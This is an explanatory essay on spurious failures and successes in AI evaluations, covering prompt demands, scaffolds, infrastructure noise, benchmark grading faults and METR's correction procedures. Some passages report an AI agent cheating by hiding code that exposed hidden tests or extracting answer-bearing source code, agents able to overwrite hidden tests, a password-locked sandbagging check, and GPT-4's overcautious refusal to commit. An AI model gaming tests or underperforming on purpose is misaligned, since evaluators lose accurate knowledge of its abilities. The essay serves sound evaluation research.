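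In one of the trick problems, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but the tempting answer is $3. Larger models strongly preferred the tempting answers, so they didn't do better overall on this task. Another exception was the Pythia models, whose gap stayed roughly the same at most sizes.

Guessing may explain part of the pattern in the first two tasks. Hu and Frank measured the gap in log odds:

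$$\text{gap} = \ln\frac{p_{\text{low}}}{1-p_{\text{low}}} - \ln\frac{p_{\text{high}}}{1-p_{\text{high}}}$$

Here $p_{\text{low}}$ and $p_{\text{high}}$ are the accuracies with lower and higher demands. Suppose a weak model can solve 10% of the items and a strong one 80%, and that both guess when they don't know the answer and are given two options. They score 55% and 90% with options, and 10% and 80% without them. The gap is 2.4 for the weak model and 0.8 for the strong one, although neither had any trouble with the task's demands. The grammar comparison avoids this problem because both versions offer two choices, and the word comparison avoids it because both versions measure the probability of the same word.

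Hu and Frank also tested the model OLMo 7B at ten points during its training. On the digit analogies and word prediction, the less demanding method revealed the ability earlier. An ability can therefore seem to appear suddenly at a certain size or stage of training partly because the model has become better at handling the test.

Which method is less demanding varies by test. Listing the possible answers helped on the digit analogies, but requiring a letter as the answer made three large models do worse in the asthma experiment.

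### GPT-4 and the faux pas

A model can also fail because it won't commit to an answer. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, tested people and models on theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think and know. GPT-4 matched or beat people on every test except the one on faux pas, which are remarks that the speaker doesn't realise are hurtful.

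In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains, and her friend Lisa calls them horrible and hopes she will replace them. The test asks whether Lisa knew that the curtains were new, and the expected answer is "no". GPT-4 recognised that the remark would hurt Jill, but usually replied that the story didn't make clear what Lisa knew. Only two of the GPT models' 349 responses stated that the speaker did know.

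Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations. GPT-4 might have failed to infer what Lisa knew, generated several possibilities without ranking them, or identified the most likely one but been too cautious to commit to it. When they asked instead whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or didn't know, GPT-4 answered correctly every time.

That result alone didn't rule out a shortcut, because "didn't know" was the correct answer to every story. Meta's Llama 2 70B had beaten people on the original test, perhaps for this reason. So the researchers wrote new stories in three versions, one suggesting the speaker didn't know, one suggesting the speaker knew, and one neutral. GPT-4's answers changed with the clues, as people's did. Llama 2's answers didn't differ significantly between the neutral version and the one suggesting the speaker knew, so its perfect score was probably a spurious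 success.

The share of "unsure" answers shows that GPT-4 remained more cautious than people even with the new question:

| Version of the story | GPT-4 unsure | People unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests the speaker didn't know | 6 of 90 (7%) | 11 of 303 (4%) |
| Neutral | 42 of 90 (47%) | 28 of 303 (9%) |
| Suggests the speaker knew | 17 of 90 (19%) | 0 of 298 (0%) |

These results support the third explanation. Strachan and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's efforts to stop GPT-4 inventing facts made it cautious, but they didn't test that. It is also debatable whether "unclear" is a wrong answer, since the story never states what Lisa knew. Marking it wrong assumes that a reader will draw the obvious conclusion, as most people do.

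The same study shows why researchers should measure human performance instead of assuming it. Critics had found that models failed on altered versions of a standard story about a hidden object, such as one with a transparent container, and had assumed that people would cope easily. Strachan and colleagues gave the altered stories to 757 people, who failed on half of the alterations. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Buckner (2019) uses the term "anthropofabulation" for scoring other minds against an inflated idea of human competence.

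### Does adjusting the test supply the ability?

Filan worries that whoever finds the magic prompt may have done the thinking for the model. That worry applies to these adjusted tests too. The risk is greater when only the model takes the adjusted test, because there is then no human score to compare with its new score.

| Adjustment for the models | Did people receive it? |
|---|---|
| Examples before nested sentences | They had instructions, training and feedback |
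| Probabilities of matched sentences | No, they judged one sentence at a time |
| Instruction to answer C or N | Yes, the same instruction |
| "More likely" question on the original faux pas stories | No |
| "More likely" question on the three-version stories | Yes |

The C-or-N instruction, which people had from the start, gives no information about grammar. The probability test doesn't give the model any either, but the researcher helps by choosing a partner sentence that differs only at the error. The model never has to find the error or decide that a sentence is bad enough to reject. The test is therefore good evidence that the model distinguishes the two sentences, but weaker evidence that it could proofread a page.

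The new faux pas question gave GPT-4 more help by naming the two possible conclusions, so GPT-4 only had to choose the likelier one. The question didn't reveal which was correct, and the three-version stories showed that GPT-4 used the clues in the text. But GPT-4 no longer had to commit to a conclusion unprompted. If the ability being tested includes doing that in ordinary conversation, the original failure is still evidence of a weakness.

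Reasoning models raise a similar question about time. In a paper published in *Computational Linguistics* in March 2026, Millière and Rathkopf cite two experiments from 2025 in which the same model did better when it could compute for longer. In one, by Geiping and colleagues, the model had to work out whether jars or glow sticks were too big to fit. It chose the wrong object after a few internal steps and the right one after more, without receiving any new information. So extra time doesn't supply the answer, just as pencil and paper don't when someone does a long multiplication. A comparison with people would still have to report how long each side had, since a person might also do better with another hour.

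Unequal practice can also favour the model. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* gave ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the same reasoning tasks in English, Hebrew and Russian. On the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle about testing a rule, the models were significantly more accurate than the human control group in every condition except ChatGPT in Russian. Textbooks and websites have discussed this puzzle for decades, so it had probably appeared many times in the models' training data, while some of the people may never have seen it before.

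## How do tools and software limits make agents fail?

Most of the tests described so far need only a single reply from the model, but an agent works on a task over many turns. Its scaffold gives the model tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and the model replies with a request to use one. The scaffold carries out the request, adds the output to the text and calls the model again. This can repeat hundreds of times, until the model submits its work or hits a limit on time or tokens.

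The checking program usually inspects the state the agent left its computer in and ignores what the agent wrote. In Anthropic's example, an agent that says it has booked a flight passes only if the reservation exists in the database. This avoids the errors that question-and-answer tests make when extracting an answer from prose, but it makes the result depend on much more software.

### One task, step by step

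Suppose an agent has 30 minutes to read a file of shop sales, `sales.csv`, and save the total for each region as `totals.csv`. The harness creates a container (an isolated computing environment), copies the sales file into it and starts the agent. At the end, the checker opens `totals.csv` and compares the totals with the key. METR's elicitation guidelines list bugs of every kind in this table:

| Stage | Fault | What the agent does |
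|---|---|---|
| Setting up | The harness fails to copy `sales.csv` | Searches for a file that isn't there |
| Writing the prompt | The scaffold cuts off the last line, which names the output file | Saves the correct totals as `results.csv` |
| Using a tool | The prompt gives the wrong syntax for commands | Sends commands that the scaffold rejects |
| Calculating | The container crashes | Loses its work |
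| Waiting for the model | A queue at the model's server uses up 20 minutes | Runs out of time halfway through |

In every row the checker finds no `totals.csv` and records a failure, just as it would if the model couldn't add.

A fault that every model encounters can still affect some more than others. One model may read the error message, work out the right syntax and carry on, while another repeats the bad command until its time runs out. Part of that gap reflects a real difference in ability, though perhaps not in the ability the tester wanted to measure.

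Long tasks are also more exposed than short ones. If each turn carries a 0.5% chance of a fault that ends the run, the share of runs that survive is

$$0.995^{10} \approx 0.95 \qquad\qquad 0.995^{100} \approx 0.61$$

for 10 and 100 turns. The test loses 5% of the short runs and 39% of the long ones, and the results make the model look bad at long tasks.

Testers can leave out tasks that won't run, but this changes the score too. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified when it tested its o3 and o4-mini models, because of infrastructure trouble. A model that solved 334 problems would score 70.0% if graded out of 477 and 66.8% if graded out of 500.

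### Scaffolds that suit one model and not another

In September 2024, METR tested o1-preview, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models, shortly before its release. OpenAI (2024) summarised the results in the system card, a safety report released with the model. With METR's basic scaffold, o1-preview did worse than models already on the market. It struggled to use tools and respond to their feedback, but it wrote sensible plans and was better than those models at producing a piece of code in one step.

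METR then adapted the scaffold to these strengths by having o1-preview advise other models and having the agent choose among several options at each step. The resulting agent performed about as well as the best public model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did with the basic scaffold. The same changes had smaller and mixed effects on other models. The new score partly reflects the other models' work, but it shows that the first result understated what o1-preview could contribute.

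METR judged that only a small proportion of the remaining failures reflected fundamental limitations of the model. A figure of 70% spurious failures circulated in online discussion of METR's o1 evaluations, but it doesn't come from the system card, which gives no number. A METR researcher cautioned in that discussion that METR's criteria for "spurious" were broad, and guessed from work on earlier models that a small effort would fix about half of these problems. If both numbers are right, about 35% of the failures were easy to fix. Even with those fixed, the agent might have failed later in the same task for another reason.

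METR declined to put an upper bound on what o1-preview could do because it had access to the final version for only six days. In that time, a little work on the scaffold had raised performance substantially, and many of the remaining failures still looked fixable. This caution had some basis, since outside developers' scaffolds did improve o1-preview's coding substantially after its release. The METR researcher made the same point about o1, which METR had tested in an early version, and added that users will try far more prompts after release than testers can before it. One remedy is to give testers an advantage over users, such as a version of the model without refusal training or permission to train it a little further.

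Scaffolds still affected scores a year later, when the Princeton group tested Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench Hard, the test of reproducing scientific papers. The group ran every model in the same scaffold, CORE-Agent, to make the comparison fair. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic then ran the model in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming scaffold. The table combines scores from the group's *Claude Code* results page and its post *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

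| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |

Opus 4.5 appeared to be worse than the older Opus 4.1 with CORE-Agent but was far ahead with Claude Code. Opus 4.1 did worse with Claude Code than with CORE-Agent, so neither scaffold was better for both models. The researchers suggested that Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones. They hadn't tested either explanation.

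The rest of the increase came from correcting the test. To allow for small variations, the group had run each task three times by hand and accepted any answer inside a 95% prediction interval. The usual formula for three runs with mean $\bar{x}$ and standard deviation $s$ is

$$\bar{x} \pm 4.30 \, s \sqrt{1 + \tfrac{1}{3}}$$

If the runs give 0.81, 0.82 and 0.83, then $s$ is 0.01 and the checker accepts anything from about 0.77 to 0.87. But if all three give the same number, $s$ is zero and the checker rejects any other answer, even one that differs only by rounding. Some other tasks had vague instructions, and the checker failed agents that had interpreted them in a valid way. These faults affected eight tasks in total. The group checked Opus 4.5's answers to those tasks by hand and marked all eight correct. It removed a ninth task because the paper's data was no longer online.

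The final score was 95%, with two failures left. In at least one of them, the agent couldn't get incompatible software packages to work together or picked out the wrong results. About 36 of the 53 points gained came from the scaffold and the rest from the corrections. That split is rough because the group didn't publish a regraded score for the CORE-Agent run, which may have lost points to the same faults. The best agents had scored around 20% when the group built the benchmark, and few got far enough to expose the grading errors.

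### How much memory should an agent have?

An agent's score can depend on the computer it runs on, even with the same model and scaffold. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that when the company ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, as many as 6% of tasks failed because of container errors, most of which had nothing to do with the model's ability. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system guaranteed each container that amount but killed any container that exceeded it, so a momentary spike in memory use could end a run.

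Anthropic then ran the same Claude model on the same tasks under six resource limits, including these:

| Limit | Runs lost to infrastructure errors | Score compared with the strict limit |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the recommended amount | 5.8% | |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | About 2 points higher, within the range of chance |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Tripling the limit prevented most of the crashes but hardly changed the score, because most of the agents that crashed were not on their way to a correct solution anyway. Although a crash is always a fault in the test, counting every crashed run as a success would have made the score too high.

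Compared with tripling the limit, removing it altogether cut crashes by another 1.6 points and raised the score by almost 4. Even if every run that no longer crashed had succeeded, those runs would account for less than half of the gain. Anthropic found that agents could now use approaches that need a lot of memory. On one statistics task, some models begin by installing a large set of standard packages, which uses up a small container's memory before they have written any code. Others write the mathematics from scratch and stay within the limit.

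A tight memory limit favors agents that write programs that use little memory, which matters if the customer has small machines, while a generous limit favors agents that make full use of the available memory. Anthropic recommends guaranteeing each container the stated amount and killing it only at a higher ceiling, which would be about three times that amount for Terminal-Bench. Memory limits affect scores less on tasks that need less memory. Providing five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points on 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten attempts at each.

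Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leaderboard gaps under 3 points unless they know the setups matched. Even when the setups match, luck can produce gaps of that size. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks by three models in two scaffolds. The score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked.

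Token limits can hide much of an agent's ability. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) cites a study of cybersecurity tests in which performance kept rising by a similar amount each time the token budget doubled, up to 50 million tokens. A test that stops agents early therefore understates what an attacker with a large budget could do, though it may fairly measure what a company would get for the price it is willing to pay.

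### Agents that pass by doing nothing

Faulty environments can also raise scores. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, examined ten popular agent benchmarks. In seven, the setup allowed shortcuts or made some tasks impossible, and in seven the checker could misjudge the result. These are some of the faults whose size they estimated:

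| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Many requests are impossible, and the agent passes if the database stays unchanged | An agent that does nothing scores 38% |
| SWE-Lancer, programming | Agents can overwrite the hidden tests | An agent can score 100% without solving anything |
| KernelBench, code for graphics chips | The tests vary the input numbers but not their arrangement | Scores about 31 points too high |
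| WebArena, website tasks | The checker accepts irrelevant extra text and some empty replies | Scores 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
| OSWorld, Chrome browser tasks | Websites have changed since the checker's author wrote it | Scores 28 points too low |

In τ-bench, a customer may ask to change a ticket that can't be changed under the airline's rules. The agent should look up the rules and refuse, which leaves the database unchanged. An agent that never replies also leaves the database unchanged, and it scored 38%, compared with 35% for an agent that used GPT-4o. The silent agent can't look up a ticket or read a rule, so in the formula from the first section, its $c$ is zero and its whole score is $g$.

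Website changes had broken 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks in OSWorld, or 28%. This could lower an agent's score on the Chrome tasks by at most 28 percentage points, and only if the agent would otherwise have passed all 13.

Most of the faults in the table raise scores, but this doesn't show that agent benchmarks usually overstate models' abilities. An evaluator can easily demonstrate an undeserved pass by running an agent that does nothing, but demonstrating an undeserved failure requires having an agent that can do the task and noticing that the checker rejected its work. People noticed CORE-Bench's grading errors only once a model was good enough for them to matter.

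### ARC-AGI-3 and the agent's memory

A scaffold also determines what an agent remembers from one turn to the next. ARC-AGI-3 consists of puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the rules and use them on later levels. The score compares the number of actions a model takes with a human baseline. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, deliberately used the same plain harness for all companies' models.

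In July 2026, OpenAI investigated why its GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, which summarizes older text instead of deleting it, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

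OpenAI had an obvious interest in that result, but ARC Prize went on to find a large effect of its own. In September it tested GPT-6 Astra with its Standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and with a Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the hidden reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores on games that are not public:

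| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two scores most people quoted, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best in each column and come from different effort settings. The difference in effort hardly matters, because every score in the right-hand column is at least 96.7%. Changing the harness affected scores more than raising the reasoning effort from none to the maximum.

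The Standard score compares models that all have the same minimal interface. ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions, and deciding what to write down is a useful ability. But the low score partly reflects that models, unlike human players, lose their reasoning after every move.

The Provider Adapter score shows how well Astra plays with the memory features that OpenAI designed for it, which is closer to what a customer gets. But it measures the model and OpenAI's software together, and nobody outside OpenAI can see what the preserved reasoning contains. Neither score is the true one, because evaluators have to decide whether managing memory is part of the task being tested or something the software should provide.

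Models should be compared on the same harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness. This is still an improvement of about 55 points, but the other 37 or so points of the reported jump came from the change of harness.

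### Does a cheating run count as a failure?

METR had a harder problem with GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It measures an agent's time horizon, the length of task that the agent completes half the time, where length means how long a skilled person needs. METR fits a curve to the successes and failures, which has roughly the form

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k}$$

for a task of length $t$. The horizon is $h$, since the probability is 50% when $t = h$, and $k$ sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer.

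METR (2026) detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol more often than by any other public model it had tested with the same type of scaffold. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate depends almost entirely on what happens to these runs:

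| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The estimates are so far apart partly because, under the formula, a moderate change in the success rate on long tasks changes the horizon a lot. Suppose $k$ is 0.7 and an agent passes 40% of its 16-hour tasks honestly and cheats on another 30%. If the cheating runs count as failures, the success rate is 40% and the horizon is 9 hours. If they count as successes, the rate is 70% and the horizon is 54 hours.

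Counting a cheating run as a failure understates the model's capability if it could have solved the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding such runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. The resulting interval extended to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

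METR believes the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the task instructions can also affect how often a model cheats. It doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It instead judged the risk from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and from the long-term trend, and concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

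## How can a tester tell a spurious failure from a real one?

METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol varied so widely because they depended on how METR interpreted individual runs. Whenever a model fails, testers must similarly decide whether the fault lies in the model or in the test. In the early days of GPT-3, one influential view was that no number of failures could settle the question.

### Gwern's claim

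In a July tweet, Gwern (2020) reminded GPT-3 users that "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." He wrote that in the vast majority of cases where GPT-3 had failed, he eventually found a prompt and settings that worked, so the failure had been his own.

Gwern's essay *GPT-3* (2020) explains why a success is stronger evidence than a failure. An answer depends on the prompt and the sampling settings as well as on what the model has learned. A correct answer to a hard question is unlikely to be luck, so it is strong evidence of knowledge, whereas a wrong answer has many possible causes. As a rule of thumb, Gwern blamed most GPT-3 errors on a poor prompt, random sampling, too little room for text, or the way the software splits words into tokens, which can hide the letters or digits that a problem depends on. For Gwern, the question was whether any prompt works. Nobody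 can try every prompt, so a tester who keeps failing has shown only that the prompts tried so far don't work.

He compared this to giving a child an IQ test. A child is unlikely to do well by accident but can easily fail on purpose, so a psychologist first checks that the child speaks the language and isn't frightened or bored. He also cited GPT-3, which scored below chance in OpenAI's own tests on a benchmark that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Better prompts raised its score above 70%.

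The strength of the evidence from a success or a failure depends on how often models with and without the capability answer correctly. Suppose a reasonable prompt gets the right answer 60% of the time from a model with the capability and 1% of the time from a model without it. A success is then 60 times as likely from a model with the capability ($0.60/0.01$), while a failure is only about 2.5 times as likely from a model without it ($0.99/0.40$). On a yes-or-no question this asymmetry disappears, because a model that guesses is right half the time, so one success is very weak evidence.

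Repeated failures strengthen the evidence. Under the same assumptions, ten failures with ten prompts favour the hypothesis that the model lacks the capability by $2.475^{10}$, or about 8,600 to 1. This calculation assumes that the prompts fail independently, which they often don't. If all ten contain the same misleading example, the tenth failure provides almost no new evidence. Gwern is right that failures can't strictly prove that a capability is absent, but failures under varied prompts can make its absence very likely.

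### Objections to the claim

Taken literally, Gwern's claim means that no test can show that a model can't do something, because a defender can always say that nobody has found the right prompt yet. Yet Gwern himself concluded that GPT-3 was learning nothing from the examples he gave it of a parity task, in which the answer is 0 or 1 depending on whether a count is even or odd. He looked at the probabilities behind its answers, and they stayed at almost exactly 50:50 however many examples he added. Partial knowledge hidden by random sampling would have shifted the probabilities towards the right digit.

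Training the model a little on the task can provide another check. The blogger nostalgebraist preferred this method in *larger language models may disappoint you* (nost, 2021) because it removes any doubt about what the tester wants. After such training, BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller than GPT-3, did about as well on most tasks as GPT-3 did with prompts. Either GPT-3 was far more capable than its prompts had shown, or its extra size had added surprisingly little. If a model still fails after training, a badly worded prompt is no longer a good explanation. If it succeeds, the training may have taught it the skill, although nostalgebraist doubted that this mattered much in practice.

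A successful prompt can also supply part of the solution, as Filan suggested to Barnes. nost argued that when a person keeps rewriting the prompt, the test measures the person and the model together. A hint added after a failure may even reveal the answer.

Repeated attempts cause a similar problem. *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?*, a forum post from the same period, warned that users were retrying until they got a good reply and then sharing only the interesting transcripts. If a model is right 10% of the time, someone who tries 20 times has an 88% chance of getting at least one correct answer. A reply to the post argued that bad prompts distort results much more than selection does. It roughly estimated that selection can make a model that succeeds once in 100 attempts look perfect, but a bad prompt can reduce a nearly perfect model to one success in billions. Even if that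 is true, a selected transcript is still not good evidence.

An ability that appears only under unusual prompts may also matter little in practice. A reader of nost's post had tested GPT-3 on sorting lists of five whole numbers. It sorted 28% correctly from a plain description of the task, 50% with ten solved examples, and 76% with a prompt that had no examples but looked like Python documentation. Five different numbers can be arranged in 120 ways, so even 28% is far better than guessing. The Python prompt added no information about how to sort, so the score from the plain description understated the model's ability.

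Nostalgebraist replied that GPT-3 probably had no general method of sorting. He suspected it was combining compressed memories of programming tutorials, which often show a short list before and after sorting. His explanation is compatible with the reader's result, but the two suggest different outcomes for a list of 40 unusual items. A general method should still sort it, while a blend of remembered tutorials probably wouldn't. Either way, a user who simply asked GPT-3 to sort five numbers would have got the wrong order about 72% of the time.

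These objections are much weaker if the tester states which prompts, tools and effort the claim covers. "GPT-3 can't sort lists" then becomes "GPT-3 sorted at most 76% of five-number lists with three kinds of prompt and no tools." If the tester also claims that no ordinary prompt does better, anyone can refute that by finding one that does, but a success with a code interpreter doesn't contradict it. METR similarly asks testers to declare at the end of an evaluation that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically. They don't have to rule out that another team could do so by trying 100 strategies.

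### A procedure for diagnosing failures

A tester can work through the possible causes in this order:

1. Read the failed transcripts and find where each one first went wrong. This may reveal a cut-off instruction or a correct answer that the scoring program missed. If token probabilities are available, check whether the model nearly chose the right answer or gave it almost no weight.
2. Verify the item independently. Have someone solve it without seeing the answer key, or write a program that checks whether a solution exists.
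3. Run the original prompt several times to see how much the results vary by chance, then change one factor at a time, as the Macquarie group did with the restrictions on its asthma case.
4. Add control items on which the easy strategy fails. Davis's odd but meaningful questions did this for GPT-3, because a model that rejected everything unusual would get them wrong.
5. Choose the prompt on one set of items and measure its score on another, since the best of many prompts will have won partly by luck.
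6. Report every prompt tried, including the failures, with the settings and the number of attempts.

The early steps are cheap and can save a lot of work later. No prompt will repair a wrong answer key.

Control items matter because a new prompt may only replace one bad habit with another. Suppose a tester has 200 arithmetic problems, each with one extra number. In the 100 target problems, the number is irrelevant, as when five of the apples are green and the question asks how many apples there are. In the 100 control problems the number matters, because five of the apples are rotten and somebody throws them away. Assume the model's arithmetic is perfect, so that every error comes from using a number it should ignore or ignoring one it should use. These are invented results for three prompts:

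| Prompt | Targets correct | Controls correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 90 | 150 of 200 |
| "Ignore details that don't matter" | 85 | 65 | 150 of 200 |
| "Check whether each detail changes the answer" | 85 | 90 | 175 of 200 |

The "ignore" prompt makes the model ignore more numbers without making it better at telling which ones to ignore. With the original prompt, the model ignored the extra number in 60 targets and 10 controls, a difference of 50. With the "ignore" prompt, it did so in 85 targets and 35 controls, also a difference of 50. A tester who looked only at the targets would see a gain of 25 points and conclude, without justification, that most of the original failures were spurious. The "check" prompt raises the difference to 75, which shows that the model has an ability the original prompt did not bring out.

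The "ignore" prompt could greatly reduce accuracy in use. If 5% of a customer's problems contain an irrelevant number and the rest resemble the controls, accuracy falls from 88.5% with the original prompt to 66% with the "ignore" prompt.

The control set also has to be large enough. If a model gets all 10 controls right, the usual formula for the standard error, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, gives zero, which implies no uncertainty, even though a model with a true accuracy of 74% would get all 10 right about one time in 20. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don’t Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that the usual error bars are too small for tests with fewer than a few hundred items, and recommend other methods.

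### How METR corrects an agent's score

METR's guidelines apply similar ideas to agents. Testers may improve the prompts, the scaffold and the model's training using a development set of tasks, but the final score comes from a separate test set. On the development set, they look for the main causes of failure, fix all the spurious ones and try to reduce the rest. They can stop once they have addressed every major type of failure, or the five most important if new types keep emerging.

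If spurious failures still occur on the test set, testers can fix the fault and run the task again, work around the fault and let the agent continue from that point, or count the run as a success. Real failures still count as failures if the testers made a good-faith effort to reduce that kind of failure during development. A third party can read the transcripts and check how the testers classified each remaining failure.

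Counting spurious failures as successes can badly overestimate what an agent can do. Suppose an agent passes 40 of 100 test tasks, and the testers classify 30 of its 60 failures as spurious. Counting those 30 as successes gives a score of 70%. If the testers instead fix the faults and rerun the 30 tasks, and the agent passes 12, the score is 52%. In the other 18 runs, a spurious failure had hidden a real one that came later. Anthropic's experiment with memory limits suggests this is common, since preventing most of the crashes hardly changed the score. Fixing a fault can also lead to an overestimate if the fix carries the agent past a step it couldn't have managed alone.

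Rerunning failed tasks is safer, but it depends on testers classifying the failures correctly. An agent that passes each task half the time would pass about 15 of 30 failed tasks on a second attempt even if the testers had fixed nothing. The tasks it passed by luck are not rerun, so the score rises. Rerunning the whole test set with the fixes in place avoids this bias but requires more runs.

Two other METR rules also favour higher scores. Testers may not use their discretion over reruns and exclusions to lower the total. If an agent passes a task too easily, they may alter and rerun it only if the task has a clear bug or has also become much easier for people. Both rules make it harder for a developer to hide a dangerous capability. They suit METR's purpose of measuring what a moderate amount of further work could get out of a model, but a customer shouldn't expect the product to succeed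 as often as the corrected score suggests.

Testers can also check the whole procedure on a model whose abilities they already know. They train the model to act less able unless the prompt contains a password, then evaluate it without the password. If the procedure works, the final score should be about the same as it was before the training. METR suggests this check but doesn't require it.

### GSM-Symbolic and the small kiwis

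The dispute over the paper *GSM-Symbolic* shows how hard it can be to tell a spurious failure from a real one. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), most of them at Apple, turned 100 school mathematics problems from the benchmark GSM8K into templates. They generated 50 versions of each by changing the names and numbers, then tested 25 models with eight solved examples in the prompt. They reviewed by hand any question that fewer than two models answered correctly.

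Of the 25 models, 21 were more accurate on the original problems than on a typical set of new versions, often by more than one standard deviation. Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names did. Scores also varied between the 50 sets, by more than 12 points for Gemma 2 9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. Mirzadeh and colleagues took these results as signs that models match patterns from their training data instead of reasoning.

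Variation in scores between question sets is weak evidence that a model doesn't understand the mathematics. If a model has 80% accuracy, its score on 100 independent questions has a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 such sets would differ by about 18 points through chance alone. A student who understood the mathematics but made careless errors at the same rate would show the same spread.

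The drop from old problems to new ones is harder to dismiss, but Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, found that it was less general than it looked. They retested 20 of the open models and accounted for the fact that some templates are harder than others:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a + bV + u_j$$

Here $p$ is the probability of a correct answer, $V$ is 1 for a new version and 0 for an original, and $u_j$ measures how easy template $j$ is. If $b$ is negative, new versions are harder for the model than originals from the same template. The change between originals and new versions was statistically significant for only 8 of the 20 models.

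The new versions also contained larger numbers, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to match the original range. Długosz and colleagues added up the base-10 logarithms of the numbers in each problem, so that a problem with 20 and 500 gets a value of 4, and included this total in the formula. The difference between old and new problems was then no longer significant in half of the remaining cases. For five of the eight models, the difference also lost significance under all four other prompt formats they tried, two of which asked for a short Python program instead of a worked answer.

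These results don't rule out a real drop, because with only 100 original problems, a difference of a few points can easily miss significance. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 20 at the usual threshold. Długosz and colleagues found eight, though the tests aren't independent because the models all answered the same questions. The evidence supports a real weakness in some small models, partly due to arithmetic with larger numbers.

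Their criticism doesn't cover the best-known part of the original paper, an experiment called GSM-NoOp, which added irrelevant clauses to the problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average." The correct answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Accuracy dropped for every model, and by more than 65% for Phi-3-mini.

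Mirzadeh and colleagues also tried to restore the scores by changing the solved examples in the prompt. They first used eight solved versions of the same question without the extra clause, and then eight solved questions that each contained an irrelevant clause. Neither change restored the scores of the main models they examined, although the first helped some weaker models a lot. They therefore tested more than one prompt, but they did not show that all the clauses were irrelevant.

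*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tested that possibility on GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Apple hadn't released the GSM-NoOp problems, so Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses for 945 questions. With all 945 included, the drop in accuracy was close to the original one. GPT-5.5 then checked each clause and classified only 117 as irrelevant. One rejected clause mentioned that some basketball shots had later turned out to be worth two points instead of three, which plausibly changes the total. On the remaining 117 questions, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero for every model.

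In Apple's original experiment, GPT-4o fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. In the post's test, which used the version of GPT-4o that was current when Apple's paper came out, that drop disappeared. Progress between models can't explain the difference, so the choice of clauses probably does. The post instead concludes that the original findings no longer describe the strongest models.

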